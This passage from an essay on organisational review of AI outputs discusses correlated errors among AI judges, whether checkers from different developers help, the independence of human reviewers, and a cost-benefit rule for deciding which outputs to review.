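An automated checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. For example, if neither the AI that drafts a budget nor the AI that reviews it was given a notice cancelling a software licence, the reviewing AI can't catch that the budget still includes the licence.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other when they have all the information they need. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. A company that has three AI models approve a payment therefore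 has much less evidence than three independent approvals would provide.

Using a checker from another developer may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlap about as much between different companies' models as between models from the same company. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, which may have been the better reviewer.

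Human reviewers aren't fully independent of the AI either. In 86% of cases, the analysts in the farm experiment chose the method their AI agent argued for. A person's review is most clearly independent when she has her own source to compare with the output, as the manager does if the cancellation notice is in her inbox.

The second objection is that someone must answer for the result. Someone still can without review, but what they answer for changes. A finance director can take responsibility for a payment system by deciding which payments it may make, auditing a sample each month and shutting it down if the error rate rises. She would know more about its errors than a manager who signs every packet unread. This works less well for someone the system has harmed. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person to look at her own application, even if the system makes few mistakes overall.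 For uses such as recruitment, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight, so an employer there couldn't simply remove it.

People who stop reviewing may also lose the skill, as some of Anthropic's engineers feared about their coding. Dividing cases between people and AI could make this worse. A radiologist who saw only the X-rays on which the AI had low confidence would get little practice with ordinary ones, and Agarwal and colleagues note that such a system may change how difficult people expect their cases to be. A hospital could also send radiologists a random 5% of the cases the AI would otherwise decide alone. This would keep them in practice and show whether the AI was still accurate enough to decide the rest.

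### Choosing what to review

An organisation can make the choice by extending the checking rule, with measured rates in place of a reviewer's guesses and its own losses in place of hers. Reviewing every output pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

As before, p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the time a check takes. The new terms are f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, and M, the loss from each spoiled output.

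Suppose checking a line takes three minutes, reviewers catch 40% of errors but introduce errors into 1% of correct lines, and each wrong line causes 120 minutes of rework. For sums with an error rate of 0.1%, review prevents about three seconds of rework per line but adds more than four minutes of checking and new rework, so the organisation should drop it. For staffing forecasts with an error rate of 20%, review prevents 9.6 minutes of rework per line and adds about four, so the organisation should keep it. If a document contains both, a manager who is equally skilled at checking each should review only the forecasts.

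Planting errors is the most direct way to measure d and f. If an automated check is already in place, d should count only errors that the check misses, because a person who catches the same ones adds nothing. An organisation that hasn't measured any of this has little basis for either dropping review or relying on it.

Being able to undo an error lowers L, which favours less review. OpenAI's team could merge code without reading it partly because mistakes took little effort to correct. An organisation can sometimes make errors easier to undo. Holding each payment for a day before releasing it, or moving deleted files to a folder where they stay for a month, may prevent more damage than asking a tired person to approve every action.

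High stakes are a reason to keep human review only if reviewers catch a decent share of the errors. If they catch 5%, 95 of every 100 dangerous actions still go ahead. An organisation in that position needs to improve the review, limit what the system can do, or not use it for the task.

Whether human review helps depends on what the reviewer knows as well as how carefully she looks. If she has nothing to add to a better system, she can only reduce accuracy by overruling it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined evidence perfectly would never do worse with an AI's help, and would do better than either alone unless the AI's evidence already contained hers. When people combine evidence imperfectly, the person alone, the AI alone or both together may be best, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its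 evidence overlaps with theirs.

An organisation can give the system some of what a reviewer knows. If the manager knows more than the AI about the licence fee only because she received a cancellation notice, the department could forward such notices to the AI and stop asking her to check licence fees. But if two of her staff have told her in confidence that they plan to resign, she still needs to check the staffing forecast.
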